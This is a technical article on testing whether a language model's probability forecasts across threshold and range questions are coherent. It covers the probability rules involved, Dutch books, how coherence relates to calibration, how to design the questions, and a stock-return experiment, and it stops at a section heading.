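# Threshold question ladders: testing whether a language model's probabilities for one quantity fit together

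## What a threshold ladder is and what probability theory requires of the answers

A threshold ladder is a set of questions about one uncertain quantity. Each question asks for the probability that the quantity will turn out above a certain value, and the values rise in steps, so each event contains the next one. For example, any value above 30 is also above 20. Many ladders also ask for the probability that the quantity will fall between two neighbouring values. Researchers can put these questions to a language model and check whether its answers fit together as probability theory requires. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, and anyone can see this as soon as the model answers, even if the quantity stays unknown for years.

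Each threshold is a *rung* of the ladder, and the stated probability that the quantity is above it is an *exceedance probability*. A question about whether the quantity falls between two rungs is a *range question*.

For example, a model might be asked what percentage of a country's electricity solar power will supply in 2035. It gives exceedance probabilities of 0.85, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.25 for the thresholds 10, 20, 30 and 40. Asked separately about ranges, it gives 0.20 for "up to 10", 0.22 for "10 to 20", 0.15 for "20 to 30" and 0.30 for "30 to 40". Each answer looks plausible on its own, but the model rates "above 30" as more likely than "above 20", which it cannot be. The four ranges and "above 40" together cover every possible outcome exactly once, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.12.

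| Part | Stated probability | Implied by the exceedance answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.22 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.64 = −0.04 | +0.19 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.30 | 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Above 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.12 | 1.00 | +0.12 |

### The rules

Write S(t) for the exceedance probability at threshold t, and let each range include its upper end, so that a value of exactly 20 belongs to "10 to 20". For thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, the answers must obey four rules:

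- S(t₁) ≥ S(t₂) ≥ … ≥ S(tₙ): exceedance never rises with the threshold.
- The probability of landing between tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ equals S(tᵢ) − S(tᵢ₊₁).
- An event and its complement sum to one, so "up to t₁" has probability 1 − S(t₁).
- The parts of any full partition, meaning a set of ranges that covers every outcome once, sum to one.

These rules all follow from the basic axioms of probability. The important one is additivity, which means that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. "Above 20" splits into "20 to 30" and "above 30", so S(20) must equal the probability of "20 to 30" plus S(30), which is the second rule. Since no probability is negative, S(20) cannot be smaller than S(30), which is the first rule.

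Breaking the first rule is a *monotonicity violation*. An *additivity violation* occurs when the probabilities of the parts don't sum to the probability of the whole. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports an additivity violation in a model's answers about stock returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between one standard deviation below zero and zero, 0.3833 to a return between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts sum to 0.7833, about 0.033 less than the model's answer for the combined range.

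Checking only that the full partition sums to one misses many inconsistencies. The implied probabilities in the table always total exactly 1.00, because the exceedance answers cancel when the column is added up. The overshoot of 0.12 is therefore the sum of the individual gaps, some of which already offset each other. With slightly different answers, the gaps could offset completely, and the ladder would pass the check even though its "20 to 30" answer still contradicted its neighbours.

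Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, not to the words that describe them, so two descriptions of the same event, such as "up to 10" and "not above 10", must get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests language models for this requirement, called *extensionality*, as well as for monotonicity and for complements that sum to one.

### Coherence and de Finetti's theorem

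A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if all of them could come from one probability distribution. The running example is incoherent because no distribution gives a higher probability to values above 30 than to values above 20. The term goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who connected it to betting. Each stated probability can serve as a price. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.60, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no combination of such bets guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a *Dutch book*.

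The example ladder allows a simple one. Buy a ticket on "above 20" for 0.60. Sell a ticket on "20 to 30" for 0.15 and one on "above 30" for 0.64. That brings in 0.79 and costs 0.60, which leaves 0.19. If the quantity ends at 20 or below, no ticket pays. If it ends anywhere above 20, the bought ticket pays 1 and exactly one of the sold tickets costs 1. The bettor keeps 0.19 in every case, which is the gap in the table's third row. (The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is the *arbitrage profit*, a standard way to put a number on incoherence.)

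The "if and only if" means that incoherent answers always permit a Dutch book and coherent answers never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the second result to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes has satisfied everything the probability axioms require of those particular answers, so no other test of the same answers could find them incoherent.

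This test covers only the answers collected, however. If we remove the question about 30 and the range questions from the example, the remaining answers are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.25, which are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the set cannot lower measured incoherence. A short ladder is therefore easier to answer coherently than a longer one that includes the same questions.

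Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a Dutch book proves that a person is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that the person can refuse to bet and that a bookmaker could reverse the bets and give them a sure gain. Most of this dispute does not affect ladder tests, because nobody is trading against the model and the bets serve only to detect and measure contradictions. The theorem can be used this way whether or not vulnerability to bets is what makes incoherence bad.

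### Coherent, accurate, calibrated, honest

Coherence is the internal consistency of a set of forecasts, which is different from their agreement with what actually happens. The psychologist Yates (1982) drew this distinction in *External Correspondence* and warned that a perfectly consistent set of forecasts can be worthless. Forecasts that agree perfectly with events must, however, be consistent.

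Measuring *accuracy* requires knowing the outcome. Suppose the solar share turns out to be 34%. The *Brier score* of one answer is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. The example model's four exceedance answers score 0.0225, 0.16, 0.1296 and 0.0625, an average of about 0.094. A second model that assigns probability 1 to a share of 15% gives exceedance probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0. These answers are coherent, but their average Brier score is 0.5, much worse than the example model's score, even though the example model contradicts itself.

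The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends this from single rungs to a whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most x, y is now the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the threshold x, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. It comes out in the units of the quantity. For the model that is certain of 15% it equals the plain error, 19 percentage points. For the example ladder, multiplying the four Brier scores by the 10-point spacing gives a rough figure of 3.7. Strictly speaking that ladder has no CRPS at all, because the formula needs a distribution, and a distribution's F never falls. The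 example's F goes from 0.40 at 20 down to 0.36 at 30.

*Calibration* concerns many forecasts at once. Yates's illustration is a weather forecaster for whom it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and so on. *Calibration error* is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events so rated happen. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated probability, takes the difference between stated and actual frequency in each group, and averages over the groups in proportion to their size. The version in Yates's paper squares the differences, and in that form it is one of two pieces that add up to the average Brier score:

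average Brier score = Σ (Nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − dⱼ)² + Σ (Nⱼ/N) dⱼ(1 − dⱼ).

Here Nⱼ of the N answers state the probability fⱼ, and a share dⱼ of those events happened. The first sum is calibration error. The second is small only if the forecaster sorts events into groups that nearly always or nearly never happen. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.21, because the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

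Andrews says a model can be calibrated and still incoherent. For example, a model could answer "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" every day, always with 0.6 or 0.4, where each of the four combinations of answers occurs on a quarter of the days.

| "Rain" | "Dry" | Sum | Share of these days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 30% |
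| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |

On the days when the model gives rain a probability of 0.6, it rains 60% of the time (the average of 50% and 70%). On the days when it gives dry weather a probability of 0.6, it stays dry 60% of the time. The answers of 0.4 also match the observed frequencies. The model's answers to both kinds of question are therefore perfectly calibrated, but on half of all days its two answers contradict each other. This is possible because calibration only constrains averages over many cases, and coherence has to hold within each case.

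The two properties are connected when the questions cover a full partition, because exactly one part comes true. If a model's five-part ladders always summed to 1.12, its average answer would be 0.224 for events that happen one time in five, so it would be miscalibrated whatever the outcomes were. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found this pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and that its developer describes as trained for calibrated decisions. When asked separately about three labels of which exactly one applies, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average.

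Finally, *honesty* is agreement between what a model states and what it believes, to the extent that it has beliefs. Meteorologists have long applied a similar idea to people. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment from the match between a forecast and the weather. (Murphy called the first "consistency", a word that most of the literature on language models uses for something close to coherence.) A forecaster who thinks rain has a 0.5 chance, but announces 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry so that people will prepare for rain, is dishonest even though the announced probabilities are coherent. A forecaster can also be honest but incoherent, by sincerely reporting beliefs that don't fit together. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measure a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any real belief.

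Scoring can encourage a forecaster who wants a good score to be honest. If the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. The forecaster in the umbrella example can expect 0.29 instead of the 0.25 an honest forecast would give. Waghmare and Ziegel call scores with this property *strictly proper*, and the CRPS is another. But the incentive works only if the outcome eventually becomes known and the forecast can be scored.

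### Why check answers without outcomes

For many of the questions people most want answered, the outcome comes too late to be used in judging a forecast. Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2035 until 2035. Researchers could test a model on past questions instead, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that this is hard to do fairly without knowing what was in the model's training data, and that some new kinds of question have no suitable past examples.

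Comparing the model with good human forecasters used to be a reasonable substitute, but it is less so now. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is too small relative to the variation between questions to be evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer contest, but human experts as a group can no longer serve as the standard for judging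 a model's forecasts.

These near-ties are also mostly evidence about short-range forecasting. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round all resolved between January and May. We don't know how well the same systems forecast ten years ahead, and a *label-free* check, one that needs no outcomes, is most useful for forecasts that long.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models whose answers people cannot verify. The tester starts from a logical relation between questions that a person can confirm, works out how the true answers must then be related, and looks for model answers that break that relation. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not 50% is a good estimate. A violation proves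 that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which. In the solar example, 0.60 may be too low for "above 20" or 0.64 too high for "above 30". Passing does not show that the answers are correct, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

They tried this on chess engines, legal judgments and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For their monotonicity test, they asked what the men's 100-metre world record will be in 2025, in 2028 and so on, where the answers must never get slower. This was not yet a threshold ladder, because the answers were values rather than probabilities. Paleka and colleagues then applied the method to yes-or-no questions with stated probabilities and wrote out ten rules. One is that if P implies Q, then P cannot be more probable than Q. The example model broke this rule, with "above 30" as P and "above 20" as Q.

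## Writing the questions and putting them to the model

### The quantity and its resolution text

The answers on a ladder can only contradict each other if all the questions concern the same quantity. The solar share in the earlier example could be a share of the electricity a country generates or of what it consumes, with or without rooftop panels, and these shares can differ by several percentage points. If a model answers the "above 20%" question for one version and the "above 30%" question for another, it can rate "above 30%" as more likely without contradicting itself.

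To prevent this, every rung needs the same *resolution text*, a passage that fixes how to settle the question. For the solar ladder it could be:

> This question is about solar power's percentage share of all electricity generated in the country in calendar year 2035, to one decimal place. The first annual figure the national grid operator publishes determines the answer, and later revisions do not count.

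Only the number in the question itself changes from rung to rung.

Researchers who compare market prices take the same care. In *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, Portnaya (2026) compared two prices for one event, Bitcoin being above $27,000 at the end of September 2023. One came from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability. The other came from Bitcoin options. Portnaya used only pairs with the same asset, threshold and expiry, because otherwise a gap between the prices could reflect different terms rather than a disagreement about Bitcoin. Even with the terms matched, Polymarket's price was 5.6 percentage points higher on average. The questions on a ladder must be matched just as strictly in everything except the threshold.

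*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on ten ladders of six rungs each, with prompts that contained the question but no resolution text. One ladder is about whether a US house price index will exceed each of six values "by July 2027", which could refer to the July figure or to any month up to then. The events are nested on either reading, but a model's answers could reflect one reading in one session and the other in the next. Another ladder is about the share of Ukraine's Donbass region that Russia will control at the end of October 2026, but the questions don't specify which map will be used to decide. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a probability of 0.60 that the share would be at least 70% and 0.80 that it would be at least 75%. Unclear wording probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but a resolution text would have ruled out that explanation.

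The evidence should also be the same on every rung. This is harder when the model does its own research. FutureSearch reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that each forecast by the agents it tests takes several minutes, uses dozens of web pages and costs about a dollar. Asking eight questions five times each would cost about $40, and two rungs could get different answers just because the agent read different pages. FutureSearch has its agents search a frozen copy of the web, so the evidence doesn't change over time, although two runs can still find different parts of it. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) removed the search in *ForecastBench-Sim*, where forecasters read a fixed report on a computer-played game of Freeciv, a strategy game, and predict what happens in later turns.

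### Thresholds and boundary values

Thresholds that are very far apart reveal little, since almost any model will rate a solar share above 5% as more likely than one above 80%. But if the thresholds are very close together, the test mostly measures noise. For example, if a model's probabilities for "above 30" and "above 31" should differ by 0.02 but its answers vary by 0.05 from one session to the next, it will often put the two in the wrong order simply because of that variation.

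Andrews and Sarkar avoided both problems by measuring stock returns in standard deviations and placing their thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. If returns followed a normal distribution, the four resulting ranges would have probabilities of about 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, however volatile the stock was. If a quantity has no natural scale like this, a tester can first ask the model for low, middle and high estimates in a separate session, then spread the thresholds from the low estimate to the high one.

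A ladder with more rungs has more ways to be violated. With n rungs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be in the wrong order, which makes six pairs for four rungs and fifteen for six. *From Prompts to Posteriors* counts a six-rung ladder as violated if any of its fifteen pairs is out of order. The resulting violation rate can't fairly be compared with the rate for a shorter ladder, or with the rate for pairs of complements, which have only one sum to check.

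Lee and colleagues use an alternative that needs fewer questions. They ask the model for the values that the quantity has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of not exceeding. They pair this with a threshold question on the same quantity, such as whether a civilization in the game will have more than 25 cities at a later turn. If a model puts its 75% value at 22 cities and its 90% value at 27, its probability for "more than 25" must be between 0.10 and 0.25. This check is looser than a ladder, because any answer in that interval passes. The model also gives all five values together, so it can easily put them in order.

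Every possible value must belong to exactly one range. The ranges "90 to 95" and "95 to 98" both contain 95. Film scores on the review site Rotten Tomatoes are whole numbers, so a model might give a probability of 0.06 to a score of exactly 95. Its probabilities for all the ranges would then correctly sum to 1.06 because 95 is counted twice, and a tester who missed the overlap would wrongly record an additivity violation.

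The solar ladder puts each boundary value in the lower range, so its rungs must use "above" the threshold. Andrews and Sarkar put it in the upper range, so their rungs must use "at least". Either convention works if the rungs and ranges share it. The film ladder in *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses scores of 90 "or higher", 92 "or higher", 93 "or higher" and so on, so matching ranges would be 90–91, exactly 92, 93–94 and so on. The difference between "above" and "at least" can be large for quantities that take few values. The US government publishes monthly inflation to one decimal place, so the probabilities of "above 0.3%" and "at least 0.3%" differ by the probability of a 0.3% reading, which in many months is one of the most likely outcomes.

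### Why a ladder needs range questions

Useless answers can pass the checks if the model is asked only exceedance questions. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies monotonicity, because its exceedance probabilities never rise with the threshold. It also satisfies the rule for complements, because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1. FutureSearch remarks that an agent like this would be "perfectly consistent and useless". It would pass checks on complements and implications, but range questions would expose the inconsistency. The five parts of the solar ladder would each get a probability of 0.5, for a total of 2.5 instead of 1.

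The flat exceedance answers are coherent on their own because a distribution could produce them. It would put half its probability at or below 10%, half above 40%, and none in between. Asking about the ranges shows whether the model gives the middle no probability. A model that gives the same answer to every question cannot pass a ladder that includes ranges. If every answer is c, a range between two rungs must have probability c − c = 0, so c must be 0. But if the probability of exceeding 10% is 0, the probability of "up to 10" must be 1, which contradicts c = 0.

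Range questions also detect a model that has only learned to give lower numbers for higher thresholds. Such a model can give exceedance answers in the right order, but its range answers will be right only if they reflect how much the probability falls between thresholds. Adding these questions only doubles the total. A ladder with n thresholds needs n exceedance questions, n − 1 questions about the ranges between thresholds and one about the range below the lowest threshold, which makes 2n. The exceedance question for the highest threshold already covers the range above it.

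Prediction markets offer both kinds of question. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) uses prices from Kalshi, a US prediction market where some contracts pay if inflation exceeds a threshold and others pay if it falls in a given bracket. To turn threshold prices into a distribution, the study subtracts neighbouring prices, sets any negative result to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. These adjustments produce a usable distribution but remove the contradictions that a ladder test is meant to detect, so a tester should score the raw answers first.

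Ready-made question sets are a poor source of ladders because their builders tend to remove related questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces KalshiBench, a test built from Kalshi questions, and keeps at most two questions from each series to avoid redundancy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops every Polymarket question that belongs to a group of mutually exclusive outcomes, because most questions in such a group resolve "no", which would distort the study's measurement of calibration. Anyone who wants whole ladders has to collect the questions directly from the markets or write them.

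### Ladders of deadlines

In a second kind of ladder, the rungs are dates. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a Polymarket question, "US strikes Iran by...?", that traders could bet on with 63 different deadlines between January 11 and December 31, 2026. The uncertain quantity is the date of the first strike. A strike by February 28 is also a strike by March 31, so the probability must never fall as the deadline moves later. This is the opposite of the rule for exceedance, because "by this date" is the complement of "after this date".

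On February 21, the contract for February 28 cost 0.20, the one for March 31 cost 0.63 and the one for December 31 cost 0.75. Subtracting neighbours gives the ranges:

| First strike | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| By February 28 | 0.20 |
| March 1 to March 31 | 0.63 − 0.20 = 0.43 |
| April 1 to December 31 | 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12 |
| Not by December 31 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

The last row, "not by the last deadline", is easy to forget, but a partition of the dates must include it because a strike might never come, whereas solar power will have some share in 2035. Fan and colleagues use this row to separate beliefs about whether a strike will happen from beliefs about when. Before the strike, which came on February 28, traders gave it a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if it did, a chance of about 27% (0.20/0.75) of coming by February 28.

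Fan and colleagues collected 338 such ladders with 1,551 contracts by removing the date from each geopolitical question and grouping those that then matched. A later deadline cost less than an earlier one by more than 0.02 in only 0.6% of their daily snapshots. Anyone who sees such a pair can buy the later contract and sell the earlier one at a profit, which pushes the prices back into order. Nothing similar corrects a language model that answers each question in a separate session. Fan and colleagues point out that existing tests of model forecasts on Polymarket evaluate each contract separately, so they don't use the information in the ladder.

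### Questions that only look nested

If the wording of two questions differs in more than the threshold, the events may not have the logical relation the tester assumes. The threshold ladders in *From Prompts to Posteriors* avoid this risk because every rung uses the same sentence with a different number, but the risk remains in several pairs that the study uses to test complements and equivalent descriptions.

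| Pair of questions | Assumed relation | Outcome that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stock will "close below $100" / will "dip under the $100 mark" | Same event | The price falls below $100 during the day but closes above it |
| Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 / will "still be" chief executive on January 1, 2027 | Exactly one is true | Musk resigns |
| Bitcoin will trade above $120,000 "before August 1" / will stay at or below it "through August 1" | Exactly one is true | Bitcoin first passes $120,000 on August 1 |
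| Courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots / will "strike down" the restrictions | Same event | A court suspends the restrictions temporarily |

Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B gave a probability of 0.70 to "block" and 0.60 to "strike down". *From Prompts to Posteriors* lists this as a violation, but the answers are reasonable because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini's answers of 0.30 for "block" and 0.35 for "strike down" are harder to defend under any interpretation of the two terms.

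Other faults are specific to ladders:

- **Passing through a range.** A ladder on whether Bitcoin will exceed various prices at any point before 2027 is really about the highest price it reaches. "Will Bitcoin trade between $100,000 and $110,000?" does not fit this ladder, because Bitcoin would pass through that range on its way to $120,000. The question has to ask whether the *highest* price will fall in the range.
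- **Repeated events.** "Will the US strike Iran in March?" is not a range on the deadline ladder, since there could be strikes in both February and March. The range question must be about the first strike.
- **Different starting dates.** A contract opened in February may only count events from February onwards. In that case "by March 31" does not include a strike in January, although "by January 31" does.
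- **Related but weaker events.** Fan and colleagues warn their search agent that "missiles launched" does not satisfy a rule about missiles entering Israeli airspace, and that scheduling talks does not satisfy a rule about meeting in person. If one rung uses the weaker event and another the stronger one, the order of the thresholds no longer settles which is more probable.

Andrews recommends a procedure that avoids most of these faults. The tester divides all possible outcomes into parts that don't overlap, then defines every event as a combination of those parts. All the logical relations between events follow from these definitions, so nobody has to infer them from the wording.

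### Separate sessions or one prompt

Once the questions are written, the tester has to decide whether the model sees them one at a time or together, which has a large effect on the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tried both on 30 sets of questions, ten of them threshold ladders. When each question had its own chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's smaller Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B broke the rules in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, with earlier answers still visible, all three models improved markedly. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one.

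In a single chat, a model can make its answers fit by arithmetic. If it has already given 0.60 to "above 20" and 0.15 to "20 to 30", it can subtract to get 0.45 for "above 30" without using any information about solar power. Any error in the 0.60 then carries over to the 0.45. In separate sessions, the model can't see its earlier answers, so it will give 0.45 only if the process that produced 0.60 and 0.15 also produces 0.45.

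Asking the questions together tests whether a model can apply the rules of probability to numbers it can see, while asking them separately tests whether the answers that different users get would fit together. Andrews and Sarkar use separate sessions as their baseline for this reason. *From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that models can apply the elementary rules but lack a persistent common representation that would keep separate conversations consistent. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the study counts any deviation as a violation, however small, and some of the deviations between chats may be random variation.

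Another objection to asking separately is that the question itself can influence the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this *suggestibility*. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They argue that this may not be strictly irrational, since the mention of a year is weak evidence for it, and each session mentions a different year. In a test with 1,000 trivia questions and ten candidate answers for each, the small model Qwen3-8B often gave the candidates confidences that added up to more than 1. The total was higher on average for questions that the model had answered wrongly, which is consistent with the idea that the prompt influences models more when they have little information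 about the subject.

The same thing could happen on a ladder, where a question about 40% might suggest that 40% is a realistic value. One remedy is to list all the thresholds in every prompt but ask about only one. Andrews and Sarkar do this by defining all four ranges in each prompt before asking about a single event. Every session then suggests the same set of values, so differences between the answers are harder to attribute to the values mentioned in the prompt.

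### Numbers, repeats and roles

Testers commonly get a probability from a model in one of two ways. They can ask for a number in the reply, such as 0.35, or they can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word, usually divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Wang and Stengel-Eskin call the second measure P(True). P(True) requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

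The probability of the word "yes" reflects more than the model's view of the event. Li and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B whether a certain label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. For the label "entailment", the model's average probabilities were 0.11 and 0.42, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. Among the pairs where it was least certain, it answered "no" to both questions 60% of the time. The model seems to favor "no" largely regardless of the content. Using the probability of "yes" to read a ladder would lower all the parts together, so a tester should at least not mix the two methods on one ladder.

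A different weakness of stated numbers is that they cluster at round values. Most of the answers that *From Prompts to Posteriors* prints are multiples of 0.10. Such coarse answers make a model look better on monotonicity, because neighbouring rungs tie and a tie is not a violation, but worse on additivity. For example, if four parts each have a probability of 0.16 and a fifth has 0.36, they sum to 1, but after rounding to tenths they sum to 1.2.

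Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places. Rounding then changes each answer by at most 0.00005, and they point out that it can add no more than that to the arbitrage profit. By the same reasoning, rounding to whole percentages could add up to 0.005, more than twice the average profit they measured for their main model. A researcher who accepted whole percentages could not distinguish incoherence of that size from rounding. Asking for more decimals doesn't guarantee that the model uses them sensibly, but it avoids forcing the model to round so coarsely.

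Each question also needs several repeats, because most models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called *temperature*. Repeats show how much an answer varies when the question stays the same. Without them, a small monotonicity violation is hard to distinguish from random variation. The tester should also decide in advance how to handle failed replies. If a model refused mainly on extreme thresholds, dropping those rungs would shorten the ladder and make the remaining answers look more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar accept only replies in the requested format with a probability between 0 and 1, and ask again after an error or refusal. They had to repeat 4,114 of 345,500 requests to their main model, nearly always because of rate limits or errors at the provider.

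Finally, the prompt should give the model one role throughout. KalshiBench tells the model that it is an expert forecaster, and the other studies use similar phrases. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that batch, because it is unclear whether probabilities stated in different roles should agree. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving models professional personas made their choices under a budget substantially less consistent.

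### Andrews and Sarkar's experiment with stock returns

The study by Andrews and Sarkar puts most of these choices into practice. It mainly tests GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They chose it partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials, and it had the lowest arbitrage profit of the fifteen models they compared. Its baseline results are therefore not typical of language models.

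Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each date, giving a sample of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). All the dates fall after the model's release on August 5, so the returns could not have been in its training data. This precaution is necessary for measuring accuracy but not incoherence.

For each stock-day, the prompt shows the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The model then has to forecast the next day's return on the same scale. The thresholds −1, 0 and 1 create four ranges, and Andrews and Sarkar ask about every event that can be built from them. Four ranges have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Leaving out the empty one, which can't happen, and the full one, which must, gives 14 events:

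| Ranges combined | Events |
|---|---|
| One | below −1; −1 to 0; 0 to 1; at least 1 |
| Two | below 0; at least 0; −1 to 1; outside −1 to 1; below −1 or 0 to 1; −1 to 0 or at least 1 |
| Three | at least −1; below 1; anything except −1 to 0; anything except 0 to 1 |

These include a complete three-rung ladder ("at least −1", "at least 0" and "at least 1") with all its ranges. The remaining events are complements and unusual combinations that a ladder would normally leave out, and they add constraints. The set contains every possible event for these four ranges, so no other question about them could reveal anything new.

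Each question goes to the model in a new session. The system message describes the model as a probabilistic forecaster, and the reply must contain a single number with four decimals. Andrews and Sarkar ran all 14 questions five times for each stock-day, for a total of 7,000 answers, and computed the arbitrage profit for each run before averaging. The mean profit was 0.002067 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001471 to 0.002737. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. The typical contradiction was small, but far too large to come from rounding.

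They also tested whether it matters which questions are in the set, as well as how many. One comparison used two sets of eight questions about two stocks, A and B. In each set, four questions covered the ranges for stock A, and four combined a range for A with a range for B. In the "linked" set, the four combinations split a single range of A into all its possible cases, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" set, the combinations belonged to different ranges of A, so there was no such sum. Arbitrage profit was on average 0.00097 higher for the linked set. In a similar comparison with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. For ladder design, this means a few ranges that complete a sum are a harder test than the same number of scattered ones.

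### What changed the model's coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then changed one feature of the prompt at a time while keeping the 14 events.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each range and adjust by judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
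| Ask about an event together with its complement | Lower |
| Ask about two events that are not nested or complementary | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers before scoring | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Higher for most notes, up to about tenfold |

The grouping results support the arithmetic explanation. When all 14 events were in one prompt, in random order, the remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce. Grouping did not always help, since asking about pairs of loosely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about each event separately. It helped when the second question gave the model something to subtract from. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask about 14 events at once, so the near-zero result is weak evidence about the answers those users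 get.

Some gain from averaging was expected, since the average of several sets of answers can't have a higher arbitrage profit than those sets have on average. The gain was small because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Random variation therefore explains little of this model's incoherence. Other models may vary more, so tests of them may still need repeated runs.

Of the first two changes, giving the model the counts made it more coherent, but telling it to count made it less so. The contradiction from the previous section suggests a possible reason. The answers there were 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, which are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 rounded to four decimals. It looks as if the model counted the 60 returns afresh in each session and miscounted at least once, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If such slips are common, supplying the counts would prevent them and an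 instruction to count would lead to more. This is a guess from one example.

Headlines are different because they contain real information that a good forecaster might use. But across 14 separate sessions, the model may give the same headline a different weight each time. Showing the returns of a second stock also increased incoherence, even in questions about the first stock alone. More context can thus make a model's forecasts less coherent, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

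The irrelevant notes were written as if by the person requesting the forecast. The two with the largest effects were a statement of optimism and a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Notes about a phone battery at 70%, a morning coffee, fear about the stock, and having money invested in the company also raised incoherence significantly. Each note was the same in all 14 questions, so irrelevant context can cause incoherence even when it is constant across a ladder. For example, if a mention of 70% moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of an event and its complement will sum to 1.04 instead of 1.

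## Scoring the contradictions in a ladder

The answers in a ladder can contradict each other in several places and by different amounts. Scores range from a count of pairs in the wrong order to the result of a small optimization problem that uses every answer. The simple scores are easier to interpret, but each misses some contradictions.

### Reversed pairs
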